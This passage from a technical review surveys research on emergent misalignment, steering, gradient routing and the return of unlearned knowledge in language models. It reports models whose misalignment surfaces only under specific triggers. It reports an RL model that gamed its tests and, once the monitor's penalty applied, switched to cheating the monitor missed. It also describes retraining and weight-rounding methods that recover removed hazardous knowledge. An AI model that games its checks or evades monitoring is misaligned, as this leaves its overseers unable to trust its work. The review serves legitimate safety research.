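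*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared preventative steering with four alternatives, testing whether each prevented broad misalignment while still letting the model learn narrow and harmless tasks and remain coherent. Mixing in ordinary training examples worked best overall when the examples were ones that either an aligned or a misaligned model predicted much better than the other did. Steering was therefore not the best defense tested, even for a behavior with a known direction.

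### Why steering affects related traits

Steering can change traits the developer didn't intend to change. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) measured these off-target effects on word meanings in embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input.

The researchers built directions for 28 scales, such as kind to cruel and soft to hard. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, normalized the difference between each pair's vectors to length 1, and averaged the results. They then moved the vector for a word such as "winter" along one scale and asked the model to judge the word on another. For example, moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind.

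The off-target effect grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest of three Gemma 3 models, the most closely aligned pairs shifted the model's answers by an average of ten percentage points. The effects were smaller in the larger models but followed the same pattern.

The geometry explains the proportionality. If *d* and *g* are unit vectors with cosine similarity ρ, adding *cd* to the activations changes their projection onto *g* by *c*ρ, even when feature *g* is absent. At a cosine of 0.2, the projection changes by 0.2*c*, about twelve times as much as chance overlap would typically cause in 4,096 dimensions.

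Many of the scales had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, far more than chance would produce. Scales with higher cosines also tended to be those on which people rated words similarly, with a correlation of 0.76. Because this overlap is structured, a developer can predict some side effects of steering by measuring cosines beforehand. However, Kozlowski and colleagues studied only input embeddings, and features may be arranged differently in the middle layers where developers usually steer.

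Making the directions more independent can damage their meaning. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the correlation between the model's scales and human ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that some overlap reflects real relationships between concepts.

Personas overlap with useful abilities too. A model that writes fiction needs to represent villains. In a separate experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions that misaligned models had in common. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but its score for portraying a capable bad character on request also fell, from 9.3 to 3.5. When random directions were blocked instead, the score was 9.6. The intervention therefore damaged an ability related to the target, as one would expect if the two were entangled through related content.

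Some overlap is easier to avoid. Nadaf's persona subspace had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with a direction for the model's normal assistant character. When he removed the shared part from the subspace and repeated the training experiment, misalignment still fell to zero.

### How easily the misbehavior disappears and returns

A small amount of training on good data can reverse most emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%.

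The narrow habit of writing insecure code was more persistent. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good examples from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of misbehavior, while training on good examples from the original subject does more to reverse what the model learned.

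Misalignment can also remain where the usual questions don't reveal it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, its misalignment rate on the usual questions was close to zero. When they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure-code examples, the rate was 0.41%. That is low, but GPT-4o without this fine-tuning scored zero under the same instruction, so the harmless conversations had not removed all of the misalignment.

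It is still unclear how little bad training would bring the misbehavior back. Measuring this would require comparison with a model that never learned the misbehavior, and Wang and colleagues provide a rough starting point. When they varied the share of bad examples in a set of 6,000, fresh models became mildly misaligned at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. If a realigned model needed a much smaller share, that would suggest some effect of its earlier bad training remained.

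Nadaf tested erasure differently, by editing a misaligned model's weights so that they could not write to the persona subspace, then adding a vector from that subspace directly to the activations. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, which he takes as evidence that the edit suppressed the behavior rather than erased it. But the added vector bypasses the edited weights, so the result shows that the layers that read the vector still respond to it, even if the model can no longer produce it. It does not show that the model would relearn the behavior quickly. The test also measured the probabilities of prepared answers rather than answers the model wrote itself.

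### Failed replications and training capacity

Emergent misalignment does not appear reliably in every model. Nadaf cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who largely failed to reproduce it across open models. In his own tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, insecure code produced misalignment rates of 2% to 5%. The same code framed as educational produced rates of 5% to 8%, although that framing had largely prevented misalignment in the original experiment.

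Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method affects how often the model gives misaligned answers. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, with LoRA, which restricts the change to each weight matrix to a chosen rank. A lower rank leaves fewer independent ways to change the model. After training on insecure code, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with rank 1, 1.3% with rank 64, and close to 0% with full fine-tuning.

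They propose that a restricted update reuses the existing persona because doing so easily lowers the loss, while with more freedom, training can build a separate mechanism for insecure code. This resembles how a shortage of dimensions leads to superposition, except that here the limit is on how the weights can change. If they are right, some entanglement depends on the training method as well as the behavior.

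The explanation has limits. Training on bad medical advice produced a misalignment rate of about 22% even with full fine-tuning, and smaller Qwen models trained on insecure code stayed at about 2% or less at every LoRA rank. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad medical advice lies closer to general misbehavior in the model's representations, but their direct measure of this distance predicted the results only weakly.

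### When misbehavior depends on a rare context

A behavior tied to a rare context could be harder to steer away, partly because its direction is harder to find. The difference-of-means formula requires examples of misbehavior. Even with ordinary emergent misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt had to drop one training run from their transfer experiment because it produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction. Comparing a model's average activations before and after fine-tuning has a similar problem. If the behavior moves activations by a distance *s* on one prompt in a thousand and has no effect on the others, the average moves by only *s*/1,000.

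Dubiński and colleagues created suitable test cases by mixing misaligned and ordinary data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions, but to 22% of them when told to answer as a Python string. Mixing in ordinary data can therefore leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The best defense in the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues also mixes in ordinary data, so it may hide some misalignment rather than prevent it.

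These models may still use a general persona once the right context appears. If so, subtracting a direction found in another model could stop the misbehavior even if the developer didn't know the context. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in their tests. This suggests that such a direction can be detected before the misbehavior appears. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test steering, so it is unknown whether subtracting a persona would work on their models. Even if it did, the link between the context and the persona could remain in the weights.

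Other rare behaviors may have no persona to subtract. The language-switching backdoors that Antoun and colleagues studied, for example, don't involve a malicious character. Steering against French in general might stop the switch, but it would probably also make the model worse at writing French when a user asks.

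## Six Wikipedia models with graded separation of biology

In their small autoencoder, Samanta and colleagues could change the angle between two features while keeping everything else the same. Nobody can set such angles directly in a language model, so earlier tests of whether entanglement makes unlearning harmful varied something else. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) kept an image classifier fixed and chose forget sets of 3,000 training images whose activations overlapped to different degrees with those of the remaining images. Every unlearning method they tried did worse when the overlap was high. But the forget sets may also have differed in other ways that affect unlearning. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that images the classifier has memorized, which are often unusual, are harder to unlearn.

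In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model instead. They trained six language models that separate biology from other subjects to different degrees, then used the same data and unlearning methods to remove biology from each.

### Reserving weights for biology

Each model has 254 million weights and was trained on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Biology articles make up about 3.7% of the tokens and form the forget set. Wybitul and colleagues tested the models separately on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, because they are closely related to biology. All other articles form the retain set.

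To control the separation, they used selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed in *Beyond Data Filtering* as a way to remove knowledge. In each of the model's 16 layers, the method reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. It then treats the training text in three ways:

- Biology text runs through the whole model, but the method sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved set. Only the reserved weights learn from this text.
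- A random 10% of the other text runs through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the ordinary weights have to handle it alone.
- The remaining 90% of the other text trains the whole model in the usual way.

The six models used masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps and ordinary training before that. Wybitul and colleagues put the masked steps at the end because mixing even a small share of them throughout training would have separated biology considerably. They left the reserved weights in place after training to test unlearning methods on the complete models.

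### Measuring the separation

To compare two subject areas, Wybitul and colleagues took 1,024 test passages from them and averaged the final layer's activations over each passage. They scaled each average to length 1, giving one point per passage, and measured how far apart the two groups of points were.

One of their three measures is the entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues. Let φ be a point, let μ_R and μ_S be the averages of groups R and S, and let μ be the average of all points. The score is

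ES = (average of ‖φ − μ_R‖² over R + average of ‖φ − μ_S‖² over S) / ½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖²)

The numerator measures how spread out each group is, and the denominator measures how far apart the groups are. If the groups are equally large and each has an average squared spread of 1, the score is 2 when their averages are 2 apart and 200 when their averages are 0.2 apart.

The score depends on averages, so it can miss differences in the shape of the two groups. The other two measures can detect these differences. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the groups' averages after a nonlinear transformation of the points. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both groups onto random lines and measures how far the points of one group would have to move along each line to match the other.

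All three measures showed that biology moved further from the other subjects as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models form two clusters of three, one less separated and one more separated. The retain set and the related subjects also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much, even though masking treated them alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the related articles contain unlabeled biology.

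### Collateral damage at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology while lowering it on the retain set, and concentrates on tokens that the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. RMU, which Farrell and colleagues also tested, distorts activations on biology.

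Stronger settings remove more biology but also do more damage, so a fair comparison must hold the amount of forgetting constant. The researchers ran each method with four to six settings, five times each, and compared the best results when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. A rise of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before, since e^−0.4 is 0.67. The table shows how much more the loss on other text rose in the model without masking than in the most separated models.

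| Unlearning method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error bars | same order, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | about 4 times as much | no clear order |

The clearest evidence comes from weighted gradient ascent, where the six models split into the same two clusters as before. RMU also showed a fourfold difference, but it damaged the retain set about a hundred times less than weight divergence regularization did, so separation had little damage to prevent.

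Weight divergence regularization may benefit least because it doesn't use biology text, so it can't target the weights that hold biology. It changes weights throughout the model and preserves only what is needed for the retain set.

The model with 20% masking was the one exception to this pattern. RMU damaged it about as little as it damaged the well-separated models, although all three measures placed it in the less separated cluster. This may be noise, since the losses were so small and there were only four settings, or the damage may depend on something the measures don't capture.

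The related subjects were the hardest case because the unlearning methods never trained on text about them, and so did nothing to protect the model's performance on it. Under weighted gradient ascent, separation reduced the damage to these subjects as much as it did on the retain set. This matters because developers may not have a retain set that covers everything close to the target.

### What else masking may have changed

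Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking may alter other properties of the model, such as where knowledge is stored. Masking concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, which might make it easier to remove even if the activations for biology and other subjects still overlapped.

The models may also have known different amounts of biology before unlearning. Shilov and colleagues found that a fully masked model of the same design, with its reserved weights still in place, had learned only as much biology as an ordinary model would with 15% of the compute. If the same is true here, the masked models started with a higher loss, and raising it by 0.4 did not remove the same knowledge as it would in an unmasked model. It is hard to say whether this makes separation look more or less helpful than it is.

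Wybitul and colleagues list 9,689 training steps with 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, or about 159 million tokens, which is 4% of the Wikipedia text. Shilov and colleagues list the same number of steps but 512 passages per step. The figure of 16 may be an error or the share handled by one processor, but if 16 is the total per step, the models were far from fully trained.

The experiment included one trained model at each level of masking. The five repetitions varied only the unlearning, so they don't show how much two models with the same masking would differ. Since the models fall into two clusters, the results are better evidence about the difference between low and high separation than about the steps in between.

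The separation measures are based on last-layer activations, but RMU changes weights in layers 5 to 7. The measures also don't directly show whether biology and other subjects share neurons or weights. A better test would measure separation in the layers each method edits.

Even with these doubts, the experiment is the most direct evidence from language models that entanglement increases collateral damage, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. It is less clear how well the result applies to rare behaviors, because biology is a broad subject with many training examples, while a rare behavior may be a single response to an unusual prompt. All six models were also small, and nobody retrained them after unlearning to see whether separation slows the return of the removed knowledge.

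Entanglement can help removal when the overlapping items are all in the forget set. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores how strongly facts in a language model are connected to one another. Before unlearning, the model recalled well-connected facts more easily. After gradient ascent on the forget set, these facts were the least likely to survive, with average correlations between −0.14 and −0.25, probably because unlearning one fact also damages weights that support the facts connected to it. With another unlearning method, however, well-connected facts remained easier to recall.

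### Deleting the reserved weights

A developer who has confined a subject to reserved weights can delete those weights instead of using an unlearning method. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced this approach. The method multiplies the gradient at chosen points in the network by a factor that depends on the training example. A factor of 1 gives ordinary training, and a factor of 0 stops the example from changing the weights behind that point. The factor does not change the network's output on the example.

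Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits to 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty on unnecessary activity. A new decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training would probably have mixed the two groups, because an autoencoder trained on one group can also encode the other fairly well.

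The separation was less clean in a language model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The neurons were not a separable component, because the rest of the model had come to depend on them. The researchers repaired most of the general damage with 32 steps of training on web text. Even after further training on two biology examples, the loss on biology was 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text.

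Selective gradient masking addresses this dependence by running some text with the reserved weights switched off. Shilov and colleagues trained a masked model on Wikipedia, deleted the reserved weights, and compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. They expressed each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% less compute, while a negative penalty means it would need more. They also trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model's loss on biology.

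| Model | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without biology articles | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Trained without biology or related articles | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Masked, then reserved weights deleted | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they were trained on more general text with the compute saved by filtering. The masked model lost little general knowledge, but its 38% penalty on related subjects was much larger than the 7% penalty from filtering out only biology.

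The filtered models also serve as approximate controls for a model that never learned biology, although they probably learned some from other articles. The masked model took as long to relearn biology as the slower control, whereas an ordinary model treated with RMU took only 50 steps.

To rule out a difference in general ability, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when the models matched the masked model on general knowledge. The masked model took about as long as the model filtered for biology alone. But its loss on biology fell faster at first, and they suspect that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

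But the masked model had learned little biology even before deletion, when its penalty was already 85%. The result resembles filtering partly because masking kept the model from learning the subject well. Shilov and colleagues also tried a less strict version, which reserved more neurons and let biology data update some shared weights. Its biology penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after, with little loss elsewhere. This is better evidence that a model can learn a subject reasonably well and then lose most of it through deletion, but the relearning test covered only the strict version.

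### How reserved weights absorb unlabeled examples

A developer who can label all the biology text could leave it out of training. Filtering works less well when labels are incomplete, because the model can learn the subject from whatever the filter misses. Gradient routing works better than filtering in this case because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labeled examples builds useful features in the reserved weights. These features also respond to similar unlabeled examples and reduce the model's errors on them, so the ordinary weights have less to learn.

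A simplified calculation illustrates this. Let *a* be the reserved weights' contribution to a correct prediction and *b* the ordinary weights' contribution, with an error of 1 − *a* − *b*. Both start at zero. Labeled examples, a fraction *q* of the total, update only *a*, while unlabeled ones update *a* and *b* equally. So *b* grows 1 − *q* times as fast as *a*, and both stop when they add up to 1. This gives

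*b* = (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*)

If half the examples have labels, *b* is 1/3, so deleting the reserved weights removes two thirds of what the model learned. If the developer filters out the labeled half instead, the ordinary weights can still learn everything from the unlabeled half, and *b* eventually reaches 1.

Shilov and colleagues measured a much stronger effect in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the target, and they left 20% of it, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish. This leakage fell as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million weights.

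They also varied how often the labels wrongly marked English text as Spanish. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering unless the labels covered every Spanish story, but it left the model worse at English across most of the range.

Absorption can reach beyond the intended target. Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in a language model's activations. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. This helps when a developer has missed part of the target, but deleting the reserved weights could also remove related knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

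### Tests in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested gradient routing in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They added a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The text on all four subjects combined was 1% the size of the general training data, so each subject was much rarer than biology is in Wikipedia.

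At every size, removing modules gave results close to those of filtering the data, including after brief retraining on the removed subjects. In an 800-million-weight model with half the labels missing, routing did better than filtering. The routed model's loss on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. Even the 60% figure is fairly high because general text teaches a model much of what it needs to predict specialized text.

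Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also warn that abilities that overlap substantially may be impossible to separate with any method.

Reserving weights from the start does not help a developer who already has a trained model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge out of existing models with up to 35 billion weights. Each layer of these models has many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers copied the experts that the models use more for hazardous text than for general text. They then trained the copies on hazardous text, trained the original experts on general text with the copies switched off, and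 deleted the copies.

In the largest model, this lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a broad knowledge test by less than three points. But some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts and in weights that the method never trains, so Jin and colleagues also applied a light round of RMU.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the hazardous questions from 32.4% to 42.8% for the new method, and from 44.1% to 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone. This comparison gives the new method an advantage, because Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back during fine-tuning, when they could absorb hazardous knowledge, and deleted them again afterwards. Someone who fine-tuned the public version would not have these experts, so the knowledge might return faster.

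### Labeling a behavior before anyone knows about it

All of these methods need someone to label examples of the target during training. That is feasible for biology, where a classifier can sort articles by topic. But a developer usually discovers a rare behavior only after training, when it may already share weights with everything else. Jin and colleagues' method can start from a finished model, but it still needs examples of what to remove. Absorption reduces the number of labeled examples needed, but not to zero.

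In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested routing on a behavior that a monitor could only partly detect. They rewarded an 8-billion-weight model for writing code that solved arithmetic puzzles and passed a test. The monitor recognized cheating when the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but not when it removed one of the test's rules or substituted an easier puzzle.

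When Ward and colleagues penalized the answers that the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing tests but learned to remove the rule instead, which it did in about 26% of its answers. They then left the reward unchanged and let flagged answers update only a removable module. After they deleted the module, the model almost never cheated in any way, and its puzzle-solving rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before this training.

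This shows that routing can avoid teaching a model to evade the monitor. It is weaker evidence that the module absorbs kinds of cheating the monitor can't detect, because those kinds did not develop during the routed training. Replaced tests also appeared in up to 38% of answers, which gave the module far more flagged examples to learn from than a rare behavior would.

*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a direction in the model's activations can be used to label examples automatically, but not in realistic settings. The usual way to find such a direction also starts with examples of the behavior.

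## Why unlearned knowledge returns in language models

Wybitul and colleagues measured what unlearning damaged, but they did not retrain their models to see whether the knowledge of biology returned. Researchers who retrain language models after unlearning usually find that much of the removed knowledge returns, sometimes within a few dozen training steps. Most of these experiments target facts rather than a behavior with a trigger, but a developer could use the same unlearning methods on a rare behavior.

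### How RMU disrupts a subject

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is one of the methods that Wybitul and colleagues compared. Its inventors published it in 2024 together with WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU's loss as having two parts, one for forgetting and one for retention.

The developer first draws a random direction *u* and chooses a large number *c*. Let *h* be the model's activations for one token at a chosen layer, and let *h*₀ be the activations of the original model for the same token. RMU then trains the model to lower

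average of ‖*h* − *cu*‖² on the forget set + α × average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² on the retain set

The first term moves the activations for every forget token toward the same point, *cu*. Later layers then receive almost the same activations whatever the forget text contains, so they can't compute an answer. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations on other text where they were.

Neither loss term refers to any particular fact. A model could lower both by learning to detect the unwanted subject and add a large vector whenever that subject appears. The facts could stay in the weights.

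RMU's side effects suggest that it responds to the subject as a whole. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B with the WMDP forget sets. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the forget text and about 100-fold on text from the same fields that the model should have retained. It did not change on encyclopedia text, so a developer who checked only general text would have missed the damage.

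### The retraining test

Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test of whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. They start with facts that give no information about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all of these facts, fine-tune it on some, and then ask it about the rest.

Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another. A model that had never known the facts left out of retraining could learn the question format, but it would still have to guess the answers. If an unlearned model answers those questions well above chance after retraining, it must have kept the information in its weights.

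Unlike measuring relearning speed, this test doesn't need a control model that never learned the facts, because the retraining data doesn't contain the answers and no model could learn them from it. But the target must divide into independent parts. A backdoor with a single response doesn't, so a developer would still need a control for it. If the facts don't return, the result is inconclusive, because they may be gone or the retraining may have been too weak to bring them out.

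Deeb and Roger found that this retraining restored 88% of the original accuracy after unlearning with the methods of the time. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with newer methods, retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the rest. Besides RMU, they used MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward layers so that their output on forget text is perpendicular to what it was before.

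They added two techniques to these methods. One was their own, minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the directions along which activations vary most before computing the unlearning loss. The other, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang developed in 2025, removes the most common directions from each gradient before the weights change.

The table shows accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining. Years is a set of dated events from the 20th century.

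| Treatment | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% | 30.8% → 54.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 27.9% → 47.6% | 30.7% → 37.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
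| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With RMU alone, retraining restored an average of 89% of the original accuracy, almost the same as in 2024. The combination in the last row resisted retraining much better. It scored 31.6% on WMDP-Cyber after retraining, and since guessing scores 25%, that is only a fifth of the way from guessing to the original accuracy.

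The longest-lasting removal also did little general damage. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original model scored 65.1%. The last combination left it at about 64%, while RMU alone lowered it to between 46% and 57%. Lasting removal therefore doesn't have to reduce general ability more than removal that wears off. However, an MMLU average could fail to reflect the kind of damage to neighboring subjects that Ataee and Triantafillou found.

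### One suppression for many facts

The simplest explanation for these results is that unlearning suppresses a whole group of facts at once, a solution that gradient descent favors. Suppose the model's score for the correct answer to question *i* is *s*ᵢ − *g*, where *s*ᵢ comes from weights that store that one fact and *g* is a suppression shared by the whole forget set. If gradient ascent is used to lower the scores of 100 facts with equal errors, *g* receives gradient from all 100 facts and each *s*ᵢ from only one, so *g* changes 100 times as fast. When every score has fallen by 1, *g* accounts for 0.99 of the drop and the change to the stored fact for only 0.01.

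If someone retrains the model on 80 of these facts, the suppression *g* falls 80 times as fast as each of their *s*ᵢ rises. When the 80 facts have returned to their original scores, *g* has fallen by 80/81, so the other 20 facts have regained nearly 99% of their lost score without any training on them.

If unlearning works like this, a model's internal activations should still contain the facts, and models that retain more of them should recover them sooner. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on 398 public models that other researchers had produced with eight unlearning methods. The models came from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Each model had learned about all the authors and then unlearned a tenth of them.

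The researchers asked each model questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming the author, and kept only the cases where the model did not give the name. They then looked for the name in the model's middle and later layers. They multiplied the activations there by a matrix of average derivatives to estimate their effect on the final layer, and converted the result into a score for every word in the vocabulary. They counted the name as accessible if any part of it ranked in the top ten.

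Their measure of residual accessibility compares each model with the original and with a model trained without the forgotten authors:

(*A* − *A*ᵣ) / (*A*ₒ − *A*ᵣ)

Here *A* is the share of questions on which the name was accessible in the unlearned model, *A*ₒ is the share in the original, and *A*ᵣ is the share in a control model that never learned the name. A score of 1 means the unlearned model matches the original, and 0 means it matches the control. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the control.

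Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher accessibility needed fewer steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Accessibility had a weaker correlation, 0.35, with the number of answers that returned beyond what the control gained from the same training. That correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, for which a developer would most want a forecast.

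Accessibility barely predicted which facts would return. The main test gave an AUROC of 0.504, where chance is 0.5, and even the best of the other predictors reached only 0.58. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that all the facts use, so reopening it brings back facts regardless of their accessibility. This fits the calculation with *g*, in which recovery depends on the common suppression and the individual facts barely change.

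Training a model to lower its accessibility score did not remove the knowledge. As the researchers increased the weight on this goal, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had only made the names harder for the score to detect.

In a separate test, which copies activations between models, some versions of RMU and of GradDiff (gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set) were found to have removed more of the knowledge. After retraining, 2.5% of the answers returned in these "deep" GradDiff models and none in the deep RMU models, compared with 80% and 70% in the shallow ones. The deep GradDiff models also scored higher on general usefulness, 0.56 against 0.44. But TOFU facts come from a short fine-tuning phase, and Deeb and Roger warn that such facts may be easier to remove than those a model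 learned in its original training.

Other methods recover knowledge without any training. Qian and colleagues tested one that rounds the model's weights to a coarser set of values, a common way to save memory. If unlearning moved a weight by 5% of the gap between neighboring values, the weight has only about a 5% chance of rounding to a different value than it would have before unlearning. Rounding can therefore undo many small changes at once. Qian and colleagues found existing unlearning methods vulnerable to such recovery. Indirect questions also exposed knowledge that direct ones did not. In one case they cite, a model could no longer give an actor's nationality but could still name the continent his country is in.

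### Changes along the most common directions

Xiao and colleagues proposed a geometric version of the same idea. They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the activations vary along each. On the text to be unlearned, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation in Llama's feed-forward activations. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor directions were smaller but persisted better through retraining.

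Their theory treats the model as approximately linear in its weights. After *T* steps of retraining, the fraction of the change reversed along direction *k* is about

1 − exp(−*c*σₖ²*T*)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 2.3% along the second.

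MCU applies this by steering unlearning toward minor directions. Combined with CIR, it lowered MLP Breaking's recovered WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 37.2% to 31.6%. Removing 32 random directions instead left it at 37.6%, so the choice of directions mattered. Without CIR, MCU lowered RMU's recovered accuracy by only about one point on each WMDP subject. If dominant directions were the main reason for recovery, MCU alone should have lowered it more. CIR contributed most of the improvement, perhaps because it acts on the weight changes themselves.

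The average activation on forget text may matter as much as the variation around it. MCU normally removes both. Leaving the average in raised recovered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 26.4% to 35.4%, which is worse than without MCU, but made no difference on WMDP-Cyber. A shift in the average affects all the facts together, like the common shift that Palit and colleagues found when their models forgot old facts while learning new ones.

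### Overlap with retained knowledge

The explanations so far involve what the forgotten facts share with each other, but their entanglement with retained knowledge could also help them return. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tested this by adding a loss term that separates forget and retain text in the model's last layer. The term increases the cosine similarity between the activations for a forget passage and its paraphrase, and decreases the similarity between forget and retain passages.

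Tang and Khanna added a separation term to SimNPO, an unlearning method that trains a model to avoid the answers in the forget set. In a 3-billion-weight Llama model, the term lowered Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score from 17.2 to 5.6. Tang and Khanna then fine-tuned each unlearned model on 40 examples from the forget set and measured the area under its recovery curve, scaled so that a larger area means faster recovery. Without the term, SimNPO lost 53% of its effect within 32 steps. Adding the term reduced the area by 0.10, averaged over three runs. When they added it to GradDiff, another unlearning method, the area fell from 0.38 to 0.13. They conclude that separation slows relearning but doesn't prevent it.

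High overlap in the last layer doesn't always lead to fast recovery, however. NPO, the method that SimNPO simplifies, had an entanglement score of 25 without the added term, higher than SimNPO's. Yet models trained with NPO barely relearned the answers with or without the term (areas of 0.08 and 0.07). NPO had suppressed the answers less to begin with, which may have left less to recover.

The separation term also removes or suppresses knowledge. When Tang and Khanna trained a model with only this term and the retain loss, a measure of how much forget text could be extracted from the model fell from 0.89 to 0.43. The slower relearning may therefore come from more thorough unlearning instead of reduced overlap.

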